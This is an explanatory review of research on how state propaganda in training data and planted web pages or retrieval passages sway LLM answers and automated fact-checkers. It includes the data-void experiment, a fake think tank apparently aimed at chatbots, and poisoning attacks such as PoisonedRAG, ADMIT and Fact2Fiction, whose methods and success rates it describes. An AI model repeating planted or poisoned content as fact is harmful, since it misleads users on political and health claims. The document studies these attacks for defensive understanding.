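*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides stronger evidence about what models absorb from the web by tracing Chinese state media from training data to models' answers. Officials produced this material to influence Chinese readers, not models, so it counts as misleading rather than poisoned content. Waight and colleagues believe its effect on models has so far been unintentional.

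Researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from China's central government and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. Two documents matched if they shared enough five-word sequences to suggest that one copied the other or that both copied a third. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest came from other parts of the web, where readers would have little reason to suspect an official script.

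The makers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested the models for memorisation. They gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state material. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models therefore probably trained on the material, but this doesn't show that it changed the opinions in their answers.

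To test that, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and gave separate copies extra training on scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets covering similar topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages said it was, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

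The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer characters with it, so the researchers looked for the same influence in commercial models by comparing answers in Chinese and English. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, translated the answers to hide the original language, and had nine assistants choose the one more favourable to China. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for questions that were not about China. When another model judged the answers, the gap was wider for larger models, at 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5. The gap also appeared with questions that real users had asked.

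The final study covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the country's main language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or a slight one in the other direction.

Only the Llama experiment gives direct evidence of cause, but the model was trained on the Chinese news last, and the most recent training data tends to influence a model most. Commercial training is also much larger and includes tuning that could strengthen or remove the effect. The comparisons between languages have other possible explanations. The questions about other countries rule out a general tendency for Chinese answers to sound more positive, but they can't separate the effect of state scripts from that of patriotic writing produced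 without official involvement. Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone and argue that state influence on training data best explains them together. That seems right, although the size of the effect in any commercial model remains unknown. The main tests used models from 2023 to 2025, and the researchers report replicating three of the studies on the newest models available at publication.

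The studies did not measure verdicts on factual claims, and a favourable answer can be true. Their results are still a reason to check political claims in more than one language. A user who asks only in the language of a country with a controlled press may get an answer that is shaped by that country's official wording but cites no state outlet.

### Fact-checks as training data

Accurate text can influence a model in the same way. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers have found that once fact-checking articles enter the training data, they may greatly improve models' answers about false narratives.

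*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations, collecting nine responses per model for each fabrication (2,268 in total). Models rejected the fabrication in 81% of responses and repeated it in 3%. The other 16% would have left a reader unable to tell whether the story was true. Models rejected stories 93% of the time when at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked them, compared with 76% for stories that nobody had checked.

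The 17-point gap may not be entirely due to the fact-checks. Fact-checkers tend to choose stories that have spread widely, and those stories also attract ordinary news coverage that could help a model reject them. In an exploratory analysis, models echoed the particular vocabulary of published corrections when those corrections had appeared in time for training. This supports the view that models learned from the corrections, but proving it would take an experiment that added or withheld fact-checks. Fact-checks also seem to help models more with rejecting fabrications than with making finer judgements. DeVerna and colleagues tested models on claims from PolitiFact, whose articles had been online for years, and without search the models still did badly on its six-point scale.

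Training on published fact-checks does not help a model judge a rumour that started after training ended. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes that developers deliberately fine-tune models on fact-checked falsehoods, labelled as false, so that the models might also resist new falsehoods.

### Removing text before training

Developers can also try to keep propaganda out. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe how the Latvian company Tilde tried this for an open model covering 34 European languages. Tilde first removed pages from blacklisted domains, including sites linked to Russian propaganda. The remaining pages still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in Russian. This fits with the Chinese results, in which 88% of the matching documents came from outside known government and news domains, so a list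 of official outlets would not have caught them.

Tilde's second filter removed Russian documents by subject. A statistical method sorted the documents into 200 clusters by the words they contained, and the team deleted every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which came to about 5% of the Russian documents. The final training set had 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, so the deleted documents held roughly 4 billion tokens if they were of average length. That is more than all the Macedonian text the team had before repeating any of it.

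The filter could not separate propaganda from accurate writing on the same subjects. The deleted clusters would also have included independent Russian-language reporting on the war and Russian-language fact-checks. If fact-checks help models as much as they appear to, some of the deleted text was worth keeping. Bergmanis and colleagues compared the model with others on grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions. These tests don't show whether the filter made the model less likely to repeat propaganda.

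The team also removed repeated text, which may be a more precise defense against a network that posts the same article on dozens of sites. In most languages, the software dropped a document when more than half of its paragraphs largely repeated text already processed. But it processed each language separately, so a Pravda article translated into 20 languages could remain in the data as 20 documents.

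## False pages in web search results

A page published this week is too new to be in any model's training data, but a chatbot with search can find and quote it within days. It also competes only with the other pages that match the query, not everything on the subject in the training data.

### From question to cited page

Users usually see very little of how a chatbot searches, but in September and October 2025 ChatGPT's website was sending each user's browser a log of the searches behind an answer. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026), a study from New York University Abu Dhabi, recorded these logs for 282 difficult research questions.

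When ChatGPT decided to search, it wrote several batches of queries, and a separate component determined whether to search further. Each query returned a list of web addresses. ChatGPT then opened a small share of those pages and cited even fewer. In the part of the study that covered citations, it cited 229 of the 9,587 pages it had retrieved, or about one in 42. An easier question would probably need fewer searches and return fewer pages. Guerra and colleagues found no rule for how ChatGPT worded its queries. Its results partly overlapped with Google's for the same words, but the researchers could not tell which search engine had supplied them.

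A chatbot's answer is usually a few fluent paragraphs with links, and it looks much the same whether the search found many reliable pages or one unreliable one. People using an ordinary search engine see the list of results and may notice if it consists of only two blogs and a forum.

### Data voids

Guerra and colleagues give the example of a parent who asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa, a supplement whose name they made up, is safe for children. If a seller had made up the name, every page containing it might come from that seller, leaving a search engine with no other pages to rank. Many false stories also have no competing pages at first, because people can't publish a correction until they have heard the story.

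Something similar happened in January 2025 after a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, writes that Russian state media reported that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen, who was there to train Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military command told NewsGuard, where Sadeghi is an editor, that it had no such instructor. Until then the name had been linked online only to an obscure 19th-century Danish immigrant to the United States, so a search for the pilot returned little except the false story. Meta's chatbot and the search company You.com both repeated the story as fact.

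Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for gaps like this. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, apply it to searches on which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". In a longer edition of the report, Golebiewski and boyd (2019) describe five types:

- Breaking news creates a void when many people suddenly search for a name or place before reporters have published anything reliable about it.
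- Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators coin, surround with their own pages and then push into public debate, such as "crisis actors" after mass shootings.
- Outdated terms are ones that people still search for after most writers have stopped using them, which leaves room for newer and often hostile material.
- Fragmented concepts are closely related ideas whose different names lead to separate sets of pages, as "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" did during a scandal in 2018.
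- Problematic queries are disturbing or loaded searches, such as whether the Holocaust happened, that keep returning bad results until someone publishes good pages that address them.

The standard example of the first type is the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Shortly after the news broke, people on several forums began coordinating to influence press coverage and search results, according to Nieman Lab (2019). They started with Twitter and Reddit, whose posts Google and Bing showed prominently when they had nothing else on a subject. Searches for the town's name then turned up false claims that left-wing groups were responsible. News coverage eventually fills such a void, but by then many of the people who searched in the first hours have stopped looking.

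### Fifty-six planted pages

Golebiewski and boyd wrote about search engines. Guerra and colleagues tested whether chatbots have the same weakness by creating data voids of all five types and publishing one page in each.

The researchers drafted 90 invented stories and kept 56. Each story had to be harmless and clearly fit its type, and ChatGPT had to find little or nothing when asked about it, although stories of the fragmented type could turn up material on the original concept. One story was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Another introduced "algorithmic sanctuary zones", places where sensors and tracking are switched off. ChatGPT-5.2 wrote a page of 700 to 1,000 words for each story in the style of a real publication, including made-up names and figures that the researchers could later recognise in an answer. Before the pages went online, the researchers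 asked ChatGPT about 23 of the stories. It denied 17 and connected the other six with existing ideas.

The pages differed in visibility, meaning how easily search engines could find them and how established the site was. Twenty were on a site more than six years old (high visibility), 21 were on new sites that Google had indexed (medium), and 15 were on new sites that search engines had to discover unaided (low). The researchers then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Sonar Pro, a model from the search company Perplexity, about each story once each in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers. The answers they analysed date from 25 days after the pages went up.

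The planted page appeared in 156 answers, or 31%. The table gives the share for each system at each level of visibility.

| System | High | Medium | Low | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78% | 14% | 0% | 33% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 0% | 30% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% | 31% |

Visibility mattered more than anything else in the experiment. The planted page appeared in 42.3% of answers at high and medium visibility combined, and in none at low visibility. The absence at low visibility probably had little to do with the chatbots' judgement, since they cannot quote a page that their search does not return. The overall figure of 31% therefore depends on how many pages the researchers put in each visibility group. It also applies only when someone asks about one of these stories, so it does not estimate how often people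 come across planted pages in ordinary use.

Guerra and colleagues found no reliable overall difference between the three systems, and could rule out any system having twice or half the average odds of using a planted page. But the systems differed in which pages they used. Gemini used pages from the established site about twice as often as ChatGPT did, and pages from the new sites only a third as often. The researchers tested for an overall difference between systems, but not for whether visibility affected them differently. All 20 high-visibility pages were also on one site, so Gemini's 78% may partly reflect how its search treated that site. Switching to another chatbot would not have been a dependable protection, but on this evidence the choice could matter a good deal for a particular page.

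Stories attached to breaking news were the most exposed, at 49% when the results for individual pages are added up, followed by new terms (33%), outdated terms (29%), fragmented concepts (27%) and problematic queries (19%). After adjustment for visibility and the other factors, only breaking news and problematic queries differed reliably from the average. Breaking news had 3.6 times the average odds, and problematic queries had less than a third of the average odds. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that search engines favour recent pages tied to a real event and that a question with a conspiracy built into it may make a model more cautious.

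All the breaking-news stories were invented details about real events, mostly trade shows and conferences. The invented claim that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine answers about it. A story about the heavily covered Jeffrey Epstein case appeared in only one of nine. This would fit the idea that existing coverage crowds out a planted page, but a single page is very weak evidence.

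The measured factors left much of the variation unexplained, and differences between individual stories accounted for nearly 37% of that unexplained variation. Eight of the 41 pages with high or medium visibility never appeared in any answer. Five features of writing and layout that the researchers expected to attract citations had no detectable effect, though only ten pages lacked them. Between the last two daily runs, the result changed for 14% to 18% of stories, depending on the system.

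### What counted as success

The study counts an attack as successful if the planted page appeared in the answer in any form. The chatbot cited the page in 144 answers, used its content without credit in five, and merely listed it among the sources in seven. An answer that quoted the page but advised the user not to rely on it would still count. Studies of fact-checkers use a stricter attack success rate, which requires the system to return the attacker's verdict. No members of the public took part in the Abu Dhabi experiment, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have believed the answers.

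Of the 149 answers that cited or used a page, 40 (26.8%) included a warning, such as a remark that no official source confirmed the story. The other 109 repeated material from the page without expressing doubt nearby. These were about 22% of all 504 answers, which is a better measure of the danger than 31%.

Even some of those 109 answers are hard to call wrong. If a page coins the phrase "algorithmic sanctuary zones" and defines it, a chatbot that repeats the definition has accurately told the user what the phrase means, although it should add that only one page uses it. Breaking news and problematic queries are closer to fact-checking, because most of those questions falsely assumed that something was happening in the world. These two types had the highest and lowest rates, so the experiment doesn't give a single figure that would apply to fact-checking.

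Guerra and colleagues conclude that a sceptical tone offers limited protection. The page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% for neutral ones and 34% for excited ones, but these differences could be due to chance. Tone had a clearer effect on warnings. Among the answers that cited or used the page, 41% carried a warning when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral. Overall, 15% of sceptical questions and 25% of neutral ones got an answer that repeated the planted story without a warning. The researchers did not test this difference, but if it is real, adding a few doubtful words to a question is worth the small effort.

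The wording of the question may also matter. When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the page appeared in 39% of answers instead of 31%. People who have just read a rumour tend to repeat its words when they ask about it, which may make the search more likely to return the page that started the rumour.

The experiment used only one page per story, so it probably understates what an organised campaign could do. A chatbot might treat several sites repeating a story as independent confirmation. But the researchers chose topics on which almost nothing else existed, and they did not test how well a planted page works when the same search also returns genuine evidence.

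### When reliable pages are scarce

Most real questions fall between a complete void and a well-covered subject. NPR reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack looked at this middle ground and found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, though NPR gives no figures for the effect. NPR's own test with NewsGuard found a related pattern in one chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, which cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a false story than in answers that succeeded. The sources may have misled the model, or some stories may have had little else written about them.

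*LLMs grooming or data voids?* examined when chatbots link to the Pravda network. In April 2025, its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question eight times per chatbot, and found links to the network in 34 of the 416 answers. Fourteen of those answers responded to five narrow questions that NewsGuard had used, and 20 responded to five questions about very specific claims on Pravda sites, such as details of supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. None responded to the three questions about well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had already debunked. Nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot.

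The researchers conclude that scarcity explains the links better than LLM grooming does, reasoning that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions. The evidence for scarcity is strong, although they wrote five of the questions to match claims that had appeared almost nowhere else, so the searches had few other pages to return. The contrast with grooming is less convincing, because a propagandist who publishes thousands of stories that nobody else covers is filling data voids, intentionally or not. The Abu Dhabi pages appeared in answers because someone had deliberately put them where there was no competition. The researchers accept that some voids may be artificial. Their results do suggest that planted pages have little effect on questions that many reliable sources already answer. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda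 in LLM Outputs*, likewise found propaganda particularly rare in answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine.

A subject with hundreds of good pages in English may have almost none in Finnish or Gaelic. Sadeghi points to tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially prone to cite Pravda articles in those languages and in Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Chatbots can sometimes make up for this by searching in more than one language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he had seen cases where the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and the chatbot found and summarised it. Someone using an ordinary search engine in English would probably have missed it.

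### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 the Guardian reported on an apparent attempt to influence chatbots through a fake think tank. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy resembles an American research organisation in its name, layout and red, white and blue colours, and publishes reports about Israel, Palestine and antisemitism. Piro, an American advertising firm, created it on behalf of the Israeli government's advertising agency.

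Much of what is known about the money comes from documents that Piro had to file with the US Department of Justice as an agent of a foreign government. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes two invoices that the European advertising company Havas Media, working for Israel, supplied with the filings. One, from April 2026, was for $900,000 to develop the project, and the other, filed in June, was for another $100,000 for two months of work. The filings describe the output as factual material to educate the American public. A small notice at the bottom of each web page discloses the connection with the Israeli government.

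The site began publishing on August 6. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) cites the Guardian's count of a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days, totalling more than half a million words. None of the reports named a writer. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) ran 12 of them through a program that detects machine-written text, and it flagged all 12. 404 Media ran three reports through a different program, which also flagged them, apart from their bibliographies. Such programs make mistakes, but few organisations could write 73 reports of that length in two days without a language model.

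The headlines are questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as "What is the Current Situation in the Gaza Strip?" The reports that journalists describe are more slanted than fabricated. One casts doubt on a UNICEF statement that 90% of Gaza's water and institutional infrastructure was damaged or destroyed. Another plays down findings of deliberate starvation by arguing that the several organisations that reached this conclusion have only added more assertions. But the site doesn't always follow the Israeli government's line. One report says there is weak evidence that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents, a theory that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted.

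Piro's agreement with the government does not explicitly mention influencing AI, and Rosenberg told Politico that the aim was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record. However, strong circumstantial evidence suggests that the aim was to influence AI. Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", which Rosenberg had advertised on LinkedIn the month before by asking how a client could make sure that AI tells its story. The Hanover site also includes a file that makes the site easier for language models to read.

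Neither Responsible Statecraft nor 404 Media measured whether any chatbot had cited a Hanover report or changed an answer because of one. Responsible Statecraft does mention evidence from the news site Drop Site that other pro-Israel websites affected chatbots, but Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale created those sites under a separate $46.5 million contract. The number of reports and the size of the budget show how much effort went into the Hanover site, but not what it achieved.

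The Abu Dhabi experiment isn't much of a guide either. The war in Gaza is one of the most heavily covered subjects in the world, so most questions about it would bring back many competing pages, and the Hanover site was only weeks old when the reports about it appeared. The site would be more likely to affect answers to narrow questions that few other pages address directly. A proper test would ask several chatbots Hanover's own headline questions and compare the answers and sources with ones saved before August 6, which can't be recreated now.

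## How planted passages change a verdict

The planted pages in the Abu Dhabi experiment competed with almost no other pages. On most subjects fact-checkers cover, a search that returns a planted passage will probably also return genuine evidence, and the model has to choose between them. Researchers have mostly studied this offline, by adding false passages to a copy of a knowledge base and counting the verdicts that change.

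### Retrieved, then believed

A planted passage has to come up in the search, and the model then has to give the attacker's verdict despite everything else it has read. Let r be the chance that the retriever returns the passage, and c the chance that the model gives the attacker's verdict once it has the passage. Then

attack success rate = r × c + (1 − r) × b

where b is the chance that the system gives that verdict without the passage. Most studies keep b near zero by using only claims that the system gets right on clean evidence.

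Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested planted passages on factual questions, which are simpler than disputed claims but work the same way here. He planted one passage for each of 921 questions among 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5-mini answer from the ten highest-ranked passages. A plainly written false passage reached the model for about 61.5% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 52.1% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives 32%, and the measured overall success rate was 32.8%. The difference comes from questions where the model gave the false answer even though the planted passage hadn't reached it.

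A passage designed as an attack reached the model nearly every time and succeeded on 83.0% of questions. Korn attributes 18 points of the 50-point gap to more reliable retrieval and the other 32 to more persuasive content.

### Experiments before ADMIT

In 2022, Du and colleagues tested three fact-checking systems built for the FEVER benchmark, all of which predate today's chatbots. They had a language model trained on news write ten articles about each claim and added these to the evidence. Accuracy fell from 71–76% to 29–52%. Even when at most one planted sentence per claim could get through, it fell to 34–61%. In a second experiment, they inserted a reworded copy of the claim into existing articles instead of adding new ones, which lowered accuracy to 33–53%.

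Most of the damage came from the content of the planted sentences rather than from the loss of the genuine ones they pushed out of the results. When Du and colleagues swapped the planted sentences for random ones from Wikipedia, accuracy fell by only about 7 points. The test favored the attacker in one respect, because the article generator worked from the exact wording of each claim and sometimes copied it.

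The main tests used only claims that Wikipedia refutes or leaves open, and accuracy fell more on the open ones. One system lost 7 points on refuted claims and 41 on open ones. Du and colleagues connect this difference with data voids, since nothing in the evidence on the open claims contradicted the planted text.

Abdelnabi and Fritz's 2023 taxonomy of attacks covers both manipulating existing evidence and planting new evidence. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that planting five texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million texts made a large language model give the attacker's answer to 97% of questions. However, according to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the PoisonedRAG attack works only when planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The 2025 paper proposes an alternative, CorruptRAG, which plants one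 text per question.

### Equal retrieval, unequal results

Wu and colleagues designed ADMIT for cases where the model also has good evidence. The December 2026 version of their study uses FEVER, CLIMATE-FEVER, SciFact (scientific claims) and HealthVer (health claims). They took 100 claims from each, half supported and half refuted, that GPT-4o had judged correctly from five clean passages. They then planted one to five passages per claim, each at most about 50 words long, to try to reverse the verdict. Each passage cost roughly 8 to 14 cents to generate.

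The table compares ADMIT with three earlier attacks. For each attack, the researchers planted five passages and the model read ten. Success rates are averages over the four benchmarks.

| Attack | Recall of planted passages | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMIT | 0.99–1.00 | 77.5% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| PoisonedRAG | 1.00 | 59.3% | 57.3% | 49.8% |
| Misinfo-QA | 0.61–0.95 | 50.5% | 45.5% | 40.5% |
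| CorruptRAG | 1.00 | 46.3% | 42.8% | 45.8% |

Passages planted by ADMIT, PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG reached the models almost every time. Since r is close to 1 for all three attacks, nearly all the difference in their success comes from c, including ADMIT's lead of 17 to 31 percentage points over CorruptRAG. Misinfo-QA, an attack from 2023, did about as well as CorruptRAG even though the retriever missed many of its passages.

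The comparison is a little unfair to CorruptRAG, which is designed to use a single text. With one planted passage, the averages over the same tests are much closer, at 46% for ADMIT, 43% for CorruptRAG and 38% for PoisonedRAG. On the health claims, CorruptRAG beat ADMIT with all three models.

Wu and colleagues wrote ADMIT's passages to account for the evidence likely to contradict them. Without this step, success against o1-mini on FEVER fell by about 32 points while recall barely changed, and the model abstained in most of the lost cases. One of their examples is the false claim that the capital of the Netherlands is not Amsterdam. GPT-4o rejected passages that simply denied Amsterdam's status, but accepted one that did not dispute the city's constitutional title and presented The Hague, where the government sits, as the capital in practice. A planted passage can therefore lead a model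 to the wrong verdict even when the model also accepts the genuine evidence.

### When some genuine evidence remains

Across 11 models, five planted passages produced the attacker's verdict on an average of 86% of claims when the models read five passages and 75% when they read ten. The passages had been prepared against GPT-4o alone, so an attacker would not need to know which model a fact-checker uses. The 75% figure is more useful because, when a model reads only five passages, all five can be planted, and the test then measures little more than whether the model accepts unanimous evidence.

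With five places for evidence, the second planted passage raised the attack's success rate by an average of 16.8 points, the third by 5.0 and the fourth by 3.1. The fifth, which could remove the last genuine evidence, raised it by 15.5. On SciFact, GPT-4o gave the attacker's verdict on 56% of claims with four planted passages and 95% with five, so a single genuine passage was apparently enough to prevent that verdict on many claims.

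But a single planted passage often outweighed genuine evidence as well. With one planted passage among FEVER's 5.4 million, the attack succeeded 58% of the time against Llama 3.3-70B, 50% against o1-mini and 44% against GPT-4o when the models read ten passages. Wu and colleagues had screened the claims only with GPT-4o, so the figures for the other two models include any claims they would have got wrong without the attack.

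Reading more passages did not reliably help. Llama 3.3-70B did worse on FEVER when it read ten passages, one of them planted, than when it read five. The success rate with five was 48%. The lower-ranked passages probably had little to do with the claim, so they added length but no counter-evidence. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) found much the same with factual questions. Their planted passage succeeded 87–93% of the time against a small Mistral model, whether the model read it alone or with up to 19 clean passages.

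### Where the model has no settled view

Wu and colleagues also sampled other FEVER claims and had GPT-4o judge each one twice before any poisoning, once from memory and once with clean passages. They sorted the claims by these verdicts, then planted five passages per claim and had the model read ten.

| Verdicts before the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Correct from memory and with clean evidence | 52% |
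| Supported one way, refuted the other | 75% |
| Not enough information both times | 98% |

In the first group, the planted text had to overcome both what the model had learned in training and what it had just read. In the last group, neither clearly contradicted the planted text, so the text only had to sway an undecided model. The middle group fits the same explanation. If the attacker's target was the opposite of the verdict with clean evidence, as in the main test, the planted passages pushed the model back towards the answer it had given from memory.

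Wu and colleagues point out that this is an association, and the groups may differ in other ways, such as how obscure their subjects are. The last group also includes claims regardless of their correct label, so the 98% measures how easily planted text sways an undecided model, not how many correct verdicts it overturns. Even so, the result agrees with what Du and colleagues found on much older systems, and it suggests that automated checks of new rumours are vulnerable to planted text.

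### Agents that keep searching

Wu and colleagues' agent ran on GPT-4o and read five passages per search. It retrieved nearly all the planted passages, and further searching didn't help it resist them. With five planted passages per claim, the attack succeeded on 88–94% of claims. On three of the four benchmarks, the attack succeeded more often against the agent than against GPT-4o with a single search.

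The agent's questions concerned the same people, places and events as the claim, so its searches kept returning the planted passages. There were five planted passages and each search returned five results, so repeated searches could easily return the same false story several times. Wu and colleagues also observed that the agent often gave a definite verdict when the evidence conflicted.

Korn's agent did much better, but he planted only one passage per question and each search returned ten. Among questions that each system had answered correctly from clean evidence, the attack succeeded on 81.9% for the system that searched once and 43.8% for the agent. His measure appears to count answers that hedge by offering both possibilities as successes for the attack. The agent's advantage is larger when only wrong answers are counted, since it gave 270 out of 921, compared with 668 for the system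 that searched once. Another design, which worked through about 2,600 passages per question, reduced the attack's success rate to 24.4%, but it took a median of 80 seconds per question, compared with about six for the single search. Korn could not tell whether this design's reasoning helped or the false passage was just a smaller part of what it read.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. Their findings may mean that further searching helps when it finds genuine evidence the first search missed, but does little when planted passages dominate the results for every likely query.

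### What a published justification reveals

Some agents split a claim into sub-questions and research each separately. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. In a planted passage, his friends confirm that the letter is real. This supports the claim as a whole but doesn't answer a sub-question about who first published the story. The genuine evidence traces the story to Scoopertino, a website that publishes joke news about Apple.

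He and colleagues tested two agents of this kind, DEFAME and InFact, along with a simple system that searched once for the whole claim. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini and judged AVeriTeC claims that they had got right before the attack. Each claim had its own collection of about 820 genuine items. When the researchers added about eight planted items to each collection, or 1% of its size, the PoisonedRAG attack reversed 42.4% of the simple system's verdicts, 33.5% of DEFAME's and 35.8% of InFact's.

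Splitting the claim therefore gave both agents some protection, though seemingly in different ways. Planted text made up 69.1% of what the simple system retrieved, 65.6% of what DEFAME retrieved, and only 24.7% of what InFact retrieved, so DEFAME's advantage must have come mostly from how it used the evidence.

The Fact2Fiction attack exploits the explanations that fact-checkers publish. The attacker first submits the claim and reads the justification. For example, one system refuted a claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening, explaining that the bill put minor limits on community gardening but did not restrict personal gardening. From that explanation, an attacker can learn which fact the verdict depends on and infer that a sub-question about the public reaction to the bill probably matters much less.

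| System and share of planted items | PoisonedRAG | Fact2Fiction | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, 1% | 33.5% | 42.4% | 8.9 |
| DEFAME, 8% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 21.2 |
| InFact, 1% | 35.8% | 46.0% | 10.2 |
| InFact, 8% | 45.3% | 59.9% | 14.6 |

The content of the planted passages again accounts for much of Fact2Fiction's advantage over PoisonedRAG. At a 1% poisoning rate on DEFAME, Fact2Fiction's text made up slightly less of the retrieved evidence than PoisonedRAG's (64.8% against 65.6%), yet it reversed more verdicts. On InFact, planted text made up about a quarter of the retrieved evidence but reversed nearly half of the verdicts. At 8%, retrieval mattered more because Fact2Fiction's passages also matched the agents' sub-questions better.

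He and colleagues removed parts of the attack to measure how much the justifications helped. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack lost 7.8 points on DEFAME and 12.4 on InFact when it ignored which sub-questions the justification emphasised. It lost only 1.5 and 2.6 points when it ignored the justification's particular facts and reasoning. The justification was most useful to an attacker who could plant only a few items, because with more there were enough to cover every sub-question and the emphasis mattered less.

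Withholding justifications would make this harder, but it would also remove a reader's best chance of noticing a wrong verdict. In one of Wu and colleagues' FEVER cases, o1-mini returned "refuted" as the attacker wanted, but in its explanation it followed the genuine evidence and rejected the planted passage. Other explanations of wrong verdicts contained hedges that might have made a careful reader suspicious.

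### Abstention when the evidence conflicts

GPT-4o seldom abstained when planted and genuine passages conflicted. The table gives its verdicts on 100 FEVER claims when it read five passages.

| Planted passages | Attacker's verdict | Not enough information | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 53 |
| 2 | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| 3 | 59 | 5 | 36 |
| 4 | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| 5 | 81 | 10 | 9 |

With a single planted passage, most of the model's evidence was still genuine, but it lost almost half of its correct verdicts and abstained on only four claims. Planting more text can also make an attack less successful. When Wu and colleagues planted one more passage and the models read ten, attack success fell in 22 of 176 cases across all the models and benchmarks. They attribute these drops to verdicts that became abstentions. Passages written separately may contradict each other, which would make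 the whole story look less certain.

An attacker who only wants to stop a fact-checker from refuting a claim also succeeds if the system abstains, and Abdelnabi and Fritz treated a verdict of "not enough information" as one possible goal of an attack. In tests by He and colleagues with 8% planted items, Fact2Fiction reversed 59.9% of InFact's verdicts and made 77.0% wrong in some way, so about 17% of the claims ended with a verdict of too little or conflicting evidence. The attack may not have caused all of these changes, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary from run to run.

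A system can also abstain so much that it stops being useful. Korn tested a design in which ten copies of a model each read one passage and then debated the answer. Under attack, it gave only 14 wrong answers to 921 questions, but it hedged on 52.2% and gave no definite answer to another 19.4%. Even without planted passages, it hedged or gave no definite answer on 41.4% of questions. His version performed much worse on clean evidence than the original design, so these results may reflect his implementation more than debate itself.

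### Newer models and live searches

The models in the ADMIT and Fact2Fiction experiments date from early 2025 or earlier. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested some newer ones in August 2026, using factual questions instead of claims. They planted one passage per question and had each model read five passages. They compared five attacks on 300 questions that the models had answered correctly from clean evidence. The table gives the attacks' average success rates over three sets of questions.

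| Model | Least successful attack | Most successful attack | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 94% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 79% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 37% | 52% | 46% |

Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 did considerably worse than the older GPT-4o, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on average. The most successful attack on GPT-5.5 was CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as out of date. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model's memory helps it reject a statement that contradicts a known fact, but is less help in deciding whether the fact has since changed. Fact-checkers often face that problem because many of the claims they check concern recent events.

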